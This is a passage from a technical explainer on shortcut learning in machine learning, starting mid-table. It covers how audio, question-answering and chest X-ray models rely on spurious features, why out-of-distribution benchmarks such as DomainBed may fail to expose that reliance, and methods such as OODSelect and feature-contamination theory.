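| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 points | 0.0 points | 26.8 points |
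| Dog, clock | -0.6 points | -3.5 points | 2.9 points |

The last column is calculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper. Birds in windy recordings were easier to recognise even for the network that had never trained on them, so the simple comparison roughly doubles the apparent effect of the wind. For applause, the simple comparison understates the effect of laughter by more than half, because laughter makes applause harder to recognise for a network that hasn't learned to use it as a cue. Each underlying score has a margin of error of four to eight points, so the size of these corrections is uncertain. Even so, the corrected comparison shows the network relying more on laughter than on wind, which reverses their order in the simple comparison.

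### Varying the encoding, and reading explanations

Another approach, shortcut testing, varies how strongly networks learn to encode the shortcut. A developer adds a second output that predicts the shortcut, then trains a series of networks with different amounts of reward for predicting it well. If the networks' errors on the groups of interest rise and fall with the strength of the encoding, the shortcut is probably contributing to those errors.

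This test connects what the network encodes to an outcome, which a single measurement of encoding does not do. Tsoy and Konstantinov's use of clean early layers is a similar intervention, because it removes the incentive to encode the shortcut and almost all the added error disappears. But training pressure rarely changes just one thing. A network trained to discard information about the background may also lose information about the bird, and its errors will then rise for a reason unrelated to reliance. A result in which the errors don't change is also ambiguous, because the training may have changed the encoding too little to affect the output.

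Post hoc explanations are meant to show which parts of an input led a trained model to its answer, and they need no retraining. Bolaños and colleagues silenced short stretches of each recording, estimated which ones mattered most to the network's answer, and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio language models described these fragments, and a text model searched for descriptions that recurred within a class. A description counted if it came from at least three of the six models.

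The explanations included laughter, male speech and speaking for the networks that had learned those shortcuts. For birds and wind they gave only "continuous sound", and someone would have to listen to the recordings to interpret that. They didn't include a clock for the dog network, which showed no sign of using one. This is a good result, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. The applause network trained without laughter also received the descriptions "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "beep" to music that the method had cut off abruptly and "explosion" to the models mistaking applause for a blast. A developer who didn't already know which shortcuts the network had learned would have found it hard to tell these descriptions apart from real ones.

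### Ranking question-answering models by reliance and by accuracy

Developers seldom measure reliance by any of these methods. They usually test a model on a data set from another source and take high OOD accuracy as a sign that it doesn't depend on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) checked whether OOD accuracy agrees with direct measures of reliance for models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage.

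All the models in the comparison had trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions. Some were among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the researchers trained others themselves. Štefánik and colleagues ranked them by accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set and on five OOD data sets. They also ranked them by reliance on five known shortcuts:

- choosing an answer that contains words from the question
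- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- matching rare words between question and answer
- preferring answers of a certain length
- choosing the first name or other entity of the type that the question asks for, such as a person for "who"

For each of five shortcuts, one study split the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured a model's reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from the first set to the second. The average drop over the five shortcuts ranged from 3.6% for the least reliant model to 7.2% for the most reliant.

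They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained one type of model, RoBERTa-Large, on each data set and measured its average reliance on the shortcuts.

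| Data set used for the accuracy ranking | τ with the ranking by reliance | Accuracy lost without shortcuts after training on this data set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD validation (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

The paper gives two slightly different values of τ for some data sets. The values above come from its main comparison, while a later table lists 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.

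A τ of 0.70 means that SQuAD accuracy and measured reliance agree on the order of about 85% of pairs. For NaturalQuestions the share is about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the in-distribution test was much more informative about reliance than this OOD test. Averaging accuracy over all five OOD data sets gave a τ of 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone and worse than TriviaQA, so adding more test sets does not reliably help.

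The mismatch can affect which model a developer chooses. Štefánik and colleagues report that the model with the highest accuracy on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions relied on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model, though their published averages of 4.65% and 3.61% give a difference of 29%. The absolute difference is about one percentage point, so the choice would matter only where shortcuts fail often. Choosing by accuracy on NewsQA would miss the most robust model despite that dataset's high τ, while choosing by accuracy on SearchQA would happen to select it, even though its τ is only 0.25.

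One reason OOD accuracy can miss reliance is that data sets share shortcuts. If a shortcut also works on most questions in the new data set, a model that relies on it loses little accuracy there and may even do better than a model that doesn't. The last column supports this explanation. Models trained on the OOD data sets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, which they shouldn't have learned to do if their training data lacked those shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD model when the shortcuts didn't apply. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three and four, respectively, of the seven shortcuts tested in this experiment.

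Sharing can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on TriviaQA rely strongly on the shortcuts, yet accuracy on TriviaQA tracks reliance best. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions tracks it worst, even though training on that data set produces little reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text, so accuracy on these data sets may depend mainly on how well a model handles the unfamiliar layout.

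The figures come from only about ten models, so unrelated rankings would often produce a τ of 0.25 in either direction by chance (a calculation not in the paper). The gap between 0.09 and 0.70 is probably real, but the order of the top four data sets could easily change with other models. The measure of reliance also has the problem seen with the sound recordings. If questions that the shortcuts can't solve are harder in general, a more capable model will show a smaller drop even if it uses the shortcuts just as much. Accuracy and measured reliance would then agree partly because both reflect ability. On SQuAD they also come from the same questions, which may raise that τ further. The study shows that OOD test sets differ greatly in how well accuracy on them agrees with this measure, but the high correlations are weaker evidence that accuracy reflects reliance itself.

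### Chest X-rays and the hospital as a shortcut

In the best-known case of an internal test that kept the shortcut, Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a pneumonia classifier recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. To see how well such a classifier can score, suppose a test set contains equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and that 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1% at the second. A classifier that uses only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low one. Developers often judge such classifiers by their AUC, which is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.78, which would look like moderate diagnostic skill. Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, the same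 as guessing.

Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would therefore reveal this classifier's reliance without any outside data. Its score would also drop at a third hospital, but a different X-ray machine or mix of patients might lower it too, so a drop there is, on its own, weaker evidence of reliance than the comparison within hospitals.

A treatment can also be a shortcut. CXR-14, one of the data sets Izmailov and colleagues used, contains X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. In the validation data, 300 of the 504 X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a drain. A network that relies on drains can score well on such data, but it detects patients who have already been diagnosed. Izmailov and colleagues therefore calculated one AUC for distinguishing healthy patients from sick patients with a drain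 and another for distinguishing them from sick patients without one, and reported the lower of the two.

Retraining the last layer helped less consistently here than on Waterbirds. One reason is that the data appear to contain no X-rays of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so researchers can't build a balanced set in which the drain carries no information. For the same reason, they can't use these images to measure how often the network would give a false alarm when a patient's lung has recovered but the drain is still in place.

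## What held-out data must contain to expose reliance

A test at a second hospital reveals little about a network's reliance on chest drains if most patients there with a collapsed lung also have drains. Many standard out-of-distribution benchmarks may have the same weakness, which would help to explain why shortcuts seem to harm performance so little on them.

Most of these benchmarks come from domain generalisation, a field that develops methods for training in several environments and predicting well in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on DomainBed, a suite of seven data sets that each contain several environments. Carefully tuned ERM matched the best methods designed for domain generalisation, and no algorithm beat it by more than 1%. *Domain Generalization* (2025) lists later studies with similar results,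 including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version of ERM outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed.

On many benchmarks, ID accuracy is also a good guide to OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between the two across a wide range of models. Their tests included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. They named the pattern accuracy on the line. Its definition passes each accuracy through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. The pattern holds if some slope b and small tolerance ε satisfy the following for every model f:

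$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \varepsilon$$

When b is positive, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues call this pattern useful for model selection, because a developer can pick the model with the best ID accuracy and expect it to do well on OOD data too.

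On these benchmarks, the models with the best ID accuracy usually don't do badly on OOD data. They often should if much of their ID accuracy came from shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often taken these results as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice.

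### How far the shortcut has to shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the test data instead. They call a benchmark misspecified if its OOD data don't shift the shortcut in a way that harms the models relying on it. On a well-specified benchmark, using the shortcut lowers OOD accuracy. Write $f_{\text{core}}$ for the best classifier that uses only the core feature, and $f_{\text{all}}$ for the classifier that makes the best use of both features on the training distribution. The requirement then amounts to

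$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{core}}) > \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{all}}).$$

A workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes the shifts that expose reliance on a shortcut. Either the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, or its signal-to-noise ratio (its strength relative to random variation) falls far enough.

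A small example, which comes from neither paper, shows how far that is. The label y is +1 or -1, equally often. In training, the classifier receives a core measurement and a shortcut measurement, each equal to y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the test environment, the shortcut measurement is a·y plus noise, so a = 1 means no change, a = 0 means that the shortcut carries no information, and a = -1 means a full reversal. The classifier goes by the sign of

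$$\text{core} + r \cdot \text{shortcut},$$

where r is its reliance on the shortcut. Its ID accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+r)/\sqrt{1+r^2}\big)$, which is highest at r = 1, and its OOD accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+ar)/\sqrt{1+r^2}\big)$.

| Reliance r | ID accuracy | OOD, a = 0.7 | OOD, a = 0.41 | OOD, a = 0 | OOD, a = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
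| 1 | 92.1% | 88.5% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

At a = 0.7, the classifiers that use the shortcut lose some accuracy but still beat the one that ignores it. Full reliance becomes a disadvantage only when a falls below √2 - 1, or about 0.41. If the core signal is c times its noise and the shortcut signal s times its noise, the general threshold is

$$a < \frac{c}{c + \sqrt{c^2 + s^2}},$$

which is always less than one half. In this example, therefore, a shortcut that keeps half its strength in the new environment still helps the classifier trained to use it. A stronger shortcut has to weaken more before it does harm, and with c = 1 and s = 3 the threshold is 0.24. Extra noise can have the same effect as a weaker signal. With c = s = 1 and a = 1, the noise in the shortcut would have to grow by more than 73%.

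The table also shows why "accuracy on the line" disappears on a well-specified benchmark. As reliance increases, ID accuracy rises, but OOD accuracy falls at a = 0 and a = -1, so ranking the classifiers by ID accuracy reverses their OOD ranking. At a = 0.41, OOD accuracy rises and then falls, so it correlates only weakly with ID accuracy.

These classifiers differ only in their reliance on the shortcut, whereas real models also differ in how well they recognise the core feature. Suppose a better network halves the noise in the core measurement and again weights the two measurements optimally for the training data. Its ID accuracy rises from 92.1% to 98.7%, and its accuracy with the shortcut reversed rises from 50% to 91.0%. It would score 97.7% in the reversed environment if it ignored the shortcut, so the two accuracies can rise together even when reliance still causes errors. A positive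 correlation across a mixed collection of models is therefore a reason to suspect that a benchmark is misspecified, but not proof.

### Which benchmarks make reliance costly

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their test to data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used suite. Most of the leading OOD data sets still showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. They list the few they consider well-specified and suggest that future benchmarks use natural interventions, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also found that spurious correlations are a concern in the CivilComments text data.

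*Spawrious* (2023) had already raised a similar objection to particular data sets. In the WILDS satellite images, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, so region could serve as a shortcut. But the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, and they don't reverse that correlation. Waterbirds and CelebA contain a shortcut, but neither tests the model in an environment absent from training.

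Colored MNIST meets the requirement by design, because its test environment reverses the training correlation between colour and label. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), every existing method in the comparison scored about 10% in that environment. The researchers had chosen each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, which favours models that rely on colour.

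Whether a reversed test environment exposes reliance also depends on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) started with three versions of Colored MNIST, in which colour agreed with the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of images. Standard methods did badly only when the 10% environment was held out. Adding an environment with 70% agreement left a large gap between the worst and the median environment, but adding one with 20% agreement nearly closed it. The threshold from the two-feature model predicts this result. If the environments are equally large and the digit's correlation with the label is 0.5, as in the original data, colour's average correlation with the label in training is 0.6 with the 70% environment and 0.27 with the 20% one.

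*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts of varying strength to medical data. Domain generalisation methods did significantly better than ERM only when the shortcut was extremely strong and the test environment reversed it. In those cases, ERM relied on the shortcut completely and did worse than chance. Even then, those methods did far worse than ERM did on data without the added shortcut.

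*Domain Generalization* offers another explanation for ERM's success, which is that researchers have found ERM hard to beat mainly on data sets with covariate shift, where the inputs change between environments but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The same classifier is then ideal in every environment, so pooling all the training data is a sensible way to find it. When that probability differs between environments, which the paper calls posterior drift, ERM does better if the model also receives information about the environment. This explanation is compatible with the one based on misspecification but isn't equivalent to it, since the shift in Waterbirds, for example, is a covariate shift and still harms classifiers trained by ERM.

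The criticism of the benchmarks also does not establish how often shortcuts do harm in practice. A benchmark that keeps the shortcut at 70% of its strength is unsuitable for detecting reliance, but it may accurately represent the hospitals where developers will use the model. If most new hospitals are like that, ERM's good results on such benchmarks are a fair forecast of its performance there. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation to prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That makes sense for comparing methods meant to reduce reliance, but a set of benchmarks chosen this way would overstate how common the failures are.

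### Searching a test set for examples where better models do worse

An OOD data set can also contain examples on which the shortcut fails, in numbers too small to affect the average much. Suppose 70% of the photographs in a new environment have the familiar backgrounds and 30% have reversed ones, and three models score as follows:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD, familiar backgrounds | OOD, reversed backgrounds | OOD, all photographs |
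|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 60% | 70.5% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 50% | 74.5% |
| C | 90% | 95% | 40% | 78.5% |

OOD accuracy as a whole rises with ID accuracy, although it falls on nearly a third of the photographs. If someone has labelled the backgrounds, a researcher can find this by splitting the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such examples when nobody has labelled the shortcut, or even knows what it is. It works as follows:

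1. Train N models on the same ID data, with different architectures, pretraining and settings, and measure the ID accuracy of each one on held-out data.
2. Run every model on all d OOD examples and record the results in a matrix Z, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across the models.

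The number of possible subsets is far too large to check them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and both accuracies are first transformed by $\Phi^{-1}$. The second term, scaled by λ, keeps the total weight close to S. The weights tend to settle near 0 or 1, which gives a definite subset.

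The researchers counted a correlation below -0.3 as negative. For each data set they reported the largest subset that reached this level:

| OOD data | Examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 710 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 944 |
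| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 4,200 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

The chest X-ray models predicted whether an image showed any abnormality from a fixed list. They trained on four collections, and the OOD data came from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all the OOD images, but -0.60 on the subset of 55,000. On Terra Incognita, the wildlife data from Beery and colleagues, the correlation was 0.89 overall and -0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images. PACS gave a weaker result. Its overall correlation was 0.81, and a subset of about 8% of the data had a correlation of -0.33. For subsets with 60% of the data, the lowest correlation the search found was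 about zero.

A correlation measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. The selected X-rays make up 77% of the OOD data. If accuracy on them falls as ID accuracy rises, but accuracy on the whole set still increases, then accuracy on the other 23% must rise more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls (a calculation not in the paper). The loss on the subset may therefore be small despite the correlation of -0.60. A developer would also need the slope to judge how much harm a better ID score does.

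### What a negative correlation can establish

OODSelect searches for the pattern that it then reports, so some of the effect could be an artefact of the search. Among thousands of examples, it can find some that the better models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples with one group of models and calculated the final correlations with a separate group. On the chest X-rays, they also tried choosing the examples with one family of architectures and testing with another, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The correlation changed in strength but stayed negative for many subset sizes, which chance errors by particular models can't explain.

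The procedure holds out models but not examples. It identifies 55,000 particular X-rays but provides no rule a doctor could use to decide whether a new patient's X-ray belongs with them. Such a rule would require the selected X-rays to share a recognisable property. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, which suggests that the search finds the same kinds of example each time, but the overlap doesn't show what those kinds are.

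Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data, so using fewer examples doesn't explain the reversal. As another control, the researchers selected the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation on these was close to zero, so the researchers conclude that OODSelect doesn't merely find examples that are difficult or have unreliable labels.

The second part of that conclusion is too strong. If nearly every model gets an example wrong, accuracy on it hardly varies between models, so we would expect a correlation near zero whatever the cause of the errors. Incorrect test labels could still produce a negative correlation on less extreme examples. Suppose a third of the models detect an abnormality in an X-ray mislabeled "no finding". If those are the better models, they are marked wrong while the worse models are marked right. The same can happen if two hospitals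 apply the label differently, because models that have best learned the first hospital's convention will differ most often from the second hospital's labels.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that incorrect training labels, together with nuisance features, can also be enough to reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to put weight on input details unrelated to the class, and those details may change in a new environment. In a version of Colored MNIST, they found that the correlation was positive when there was little label noise and negative when there was more. Noisy labels also produced a negative correlation on satellite images, but the correlation stayed positive if they removed the noise or stopped training before the models had fitted all the noisy labels.

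A negative correlation on a stable subset is therefore evidence that something the models learn in training lowers their accuracy on those examples. Showing that this is a shortcut requires naming the feature and testing whether changing it changes the output. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues took a step towards this for the chest X-rays by comparing the selected patients with the rest. The share of images labelled "no finding" was about the same in the subset (39%) as overall (38%), which counts against the simple explanation that the better models just give one of the two answers more often. "Pleural other", a category for conditions of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all OOD images. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. A medical device could well be a shortcut, but a difference in how often it appears doesn't show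 that any model uses it.

The wildlife photographs give a similar hint. Images outside the subset tended to resemble the training data, such as a bobcat centred in a daylight picture, while those inside it included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. The researchers also had AI models describe what set each subset apart, with answers such as "frost" and "motion blur" for the wildlife data, but found the descriptions neither consistent nor robust.

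The pattern also depends on how the models learned. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures with text and can classify photographs without training on the benchmark. On the selected examples, these models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated, with coefficients of 0.62 to 1.00. The models may still rely on shortcuts. They may have seen neither set during pretraining, or both, so the "ID" data may be no more familiar to them than the OOD data. The selected examples are hard for models trained on particular data and may be of little use for testing a model trained on different data.

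Some researchers would say that a correlation that still holds across a whole OOD data set isn't spurious. That view is reasonable for a hospital that wants the fewest errors among patients like those in the data set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that biased associations, such as one between occupation and gender, may persist in both training and test data. A model that relies on them will then score well on average but do worse for the people those associations misrepresent.

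### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Benchmarks with labelled shortcuts can give conflicting advice about how to reduce reliance, as Waterbirds and NICO++ do. Bell and colleagues found a negative correlation between methods' published worst-group accuracies on those two, and only a mild positive one between Waterbirds and CelebA. They proposed three criteria for deciding which benchmarks to believe:

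- ERM failure: a model trained by ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that measure similar things.

To apply the last criterion, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. Since the training-side correlation alone doesn't determine this, they trained two copies of a network, one by ERM and one with extra weight on examples from small groups, and compared the probabilities that these gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

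$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{inputs, ERM model})}$$

K is large when discouraging use of the shortcut greatly improves performance on the worst group. In Waterbirds, Bell and colleagues found that K rose when they strengthened the training-side correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. K therefore depends on the shortcut's availability as well as its predictivity.

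Two benchmarks with similar values of K should rank methods similarly. The convergent validity score measures how steeply a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as the difference in K grows, so a higher score is better. The two spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
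|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | -0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | -0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | -0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | -0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, fails all three criteria. ERM does about equally well on all its groups, so there is hardly a worst group to improve. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check. Its shortcut is the continent where each organism lives, which a network can hardly tell from the picture. The data set meets the first two criteria and fails convergent validity, as a benchmark without a usable shortcut should. MultiNLI has the same pattern of results, and Bell and colleagues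 conclude that it isn't a valid test of these methods, though it may be a good test of the language task it was built for.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests. Bell and colleagues point out that K depends on the network, so one can't compare their BERT values for text with their ResNet-50 values for images. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the study, so their convergent validity scores have to rest on comparisons with image benchmarks. The negative K is better evidence because it involves no other data set. Giving small groups extra weight didn't improve the network's performance on the worst group in MultiNLI.

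Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer with a new data set calculate its K and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tried this on eight data sets and compared it with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones only. Using the closest benchmark gave the best worst-group accuracy in five of the eight cases, including one tie. The differences were often small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, the three ways of choosing gave 58.7%, 58.8% and 59.3%. The advice is plausible, but eight cases with differences of this size are weak evidence for it. Following it also requires group labels for the new data, which many developers don't have.

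Researchers developing new methods have since changed their choice of benchmarks only a little. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on six data sets, including MultiNLI. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. None of these four is among the benchmarks that failed the criteria. Bell and colleagues still want researchers to stop using CelebA. Its shortcut is a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned to each photograph, and they consider this labeling harmful to people whom the labels don't fit.

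## Test failures that the shortcut does not explain

Suppose a developer knows that her classifier relies on the ground to tell cows from camels. She tests it on photographs from a new country, and the error rises sharply. She has reason to suspect the ground, but the new photographs may also be darker, show other breeds and come from a different camera, and any of these changes could raise the error on its own. If she assumes the ground is the cause, she may balance the backgrounds in her training data when the classifier needed training photographs from the new camera.

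### Changed pairing and changed content

The earlier identity for a changed mix assumes that aligned and conflicting examples each stay as difficult as before. Without that assumption, the test data need their own error rates. Let $q$, $e_a$ and $e_c$ describe held-out data from the training distribution, and let $q'$, $e_a'$ and $e_c'$ describe the test data. The rise in error is then

$$\underbrace{(q-q')(e_c-e_a)}_{\text{changed pairing}} \;+\; \underbrace{q'(e_a'-e_a)+(1-q')(e_c'-e_c)}_{\text{changed content}}.$$

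The pairing term is the rise in error that would occur if only the animals' backgrounds changed. The content term covers everything that makes aligned or conflicting examples harder than they were.

The classifier that mislabels 2% of aligned and 40% of conflicting photographs has an error of 3.9% at q = 0.95. In the new country, q' is 0.5 and the two error rates are 10% and 50%, so the error is 30%. The change in pairing accounts for 17.1 points of the 26.1-point rise, as in the earlier example, and the change in content accounts for the other 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 points.

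This split depends on whether the pairing or the content is changed first. The formula changes the pairing first, at the old error rates. Changing the content first assigns 8.1 points to content and 18 to pairing. The two answers are close because the gap between the error rates grows only from 38 to 40 points. If $e_c'$ were 80%, the total rise would be 41.1 points, and pairing would account for 17.1 or 31.5 of them, depending on the order. Anyone who attributes a percentage of a drop to re-pairing therefore needs to state the order used.

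The content term can also include effects of the shortcut. If the grass in the new country is greener, a classifier that relies on green may mislabel more of the camels standing on it, which raises $e_c'$. The formula divides the rise in error between changes in the data, but it does not identify which features the model used.

Other methods divide the drop differently. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates such methods to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which splits a disparity into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a similar split for classifiers, using a distribution of inputs that occur in both data sets. These parts don't correspond to pairing and content. If the animal determines the label, moving cows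 onto sand and adding camera blur both change only the inputs, so all 26.1 points would count as an input effect.

The explanation for a test failure can also depend on causal assumptions. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) includes a simulation in which only the relation between inputs and labels changed. Its method attributed none of the performance drop to the inputs when given the correct causal graph, but split the drop between the two components it considered when given a wrong one.

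### A tint unrelated to the label

Nagarajan and colleagues, who developed the theory of geometric and statistical skews, also produced a large failure by changing a feature uncorrelated with the label. They randomly tinted 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, nearly all of them blue and about 20 green. When they tested a ResNet on photographs that were all green, its accuracy fell by 20% or more.

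A developer who compared tints with labels would find nothing wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to a correlation that isn't visible in the pictures. To make a blue photograph, they removed the red channel and filled the other two with copies of a single-channel picture, at 95% strength in blue and 5% in green. They reversed the strengths for a green photograph. Adding the two channels gives the same picture for either tint. Subtracting green from blue gives a copy of the picture if the photograph is blue but a negative of it if the photograph is green, so weights that separate cats from dogs in the copy tend to give the wrong answer for the negative. The weighted difference between the channels is a shortcut feature that works on nearly all the training photographs, even though the tint itself is not a shortcut feature.

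The failure diminished when 10% of the training photographs were green, as this explanation predicts. A similar experiment with handwritten digits also supports it. When the researchers split each digit's brightness equally between two channels, the difference between the channels was zero, so training could not use it. Networks trained on these digits stayed accurate when the test digits had all their brightness in one channel, while networks trained on unequal channels lost more accuracy.

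The explanation is informal because it treats the ResNet like a linear classifier. The smallest linear weights that fit only the blue photographs would give a green one a score of the same sign and about a tenth of the size (a calculation not in the paper). Something else must turn such weak scores into errors, possibly the constant that a classifier adds to its score, which doesn't shrink along with the picture.

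In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, regardless of class, and brightened the line in the test data to imitate a camera glitch. A ResNet's accuracy fell by 27% or more. The channel also held a faint copy of the picture, and when they erased that copy from the data, brightening the line no longer reduced accuracy. The network had evidently learned to use the channel for the picture, so other changes in the channel could affect its predictions.

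### Feature contamination

The tinted photographs still contained a hidden correlation with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that a network can fail without one. They study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The core features predict the label perfectly, the background features are independent of it, and the two kinds lie in perpendicular directions of the input. The network learns the background features anyway, in three steps:

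1. Each hidden unit starts with random weights, so it responds slightly more to one class. Training strengthens this preference until the unit is active on nearly all cows, for example, and on almost no camels.
2. An example changes a unit's weights only if the unit is active on it. Cows raise this unit's weights on everything that cow pictures contain, including background features such as brightness. Camels would lower the brightness weight again, but the unit is inactive on them.
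3. The unit now adds the background signal to the core signal. If the background changes in the test data, the sum can fall below zero, and the unit's output no longer carries the core signal either.

For a unit that prefers cows, the push on the weight of a background feature with value z is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{cow}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{camel}})\;\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\; z\big],$$

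where each **1** equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classes are equally common and z averages 0.5 in both. If the unit is active on every cow and no camel, the expression is 0.25. In a linear network, every example affects every unit, so the two classes contribute 0.25 and -0.25 and cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks accumulate almost no background features in this setting.

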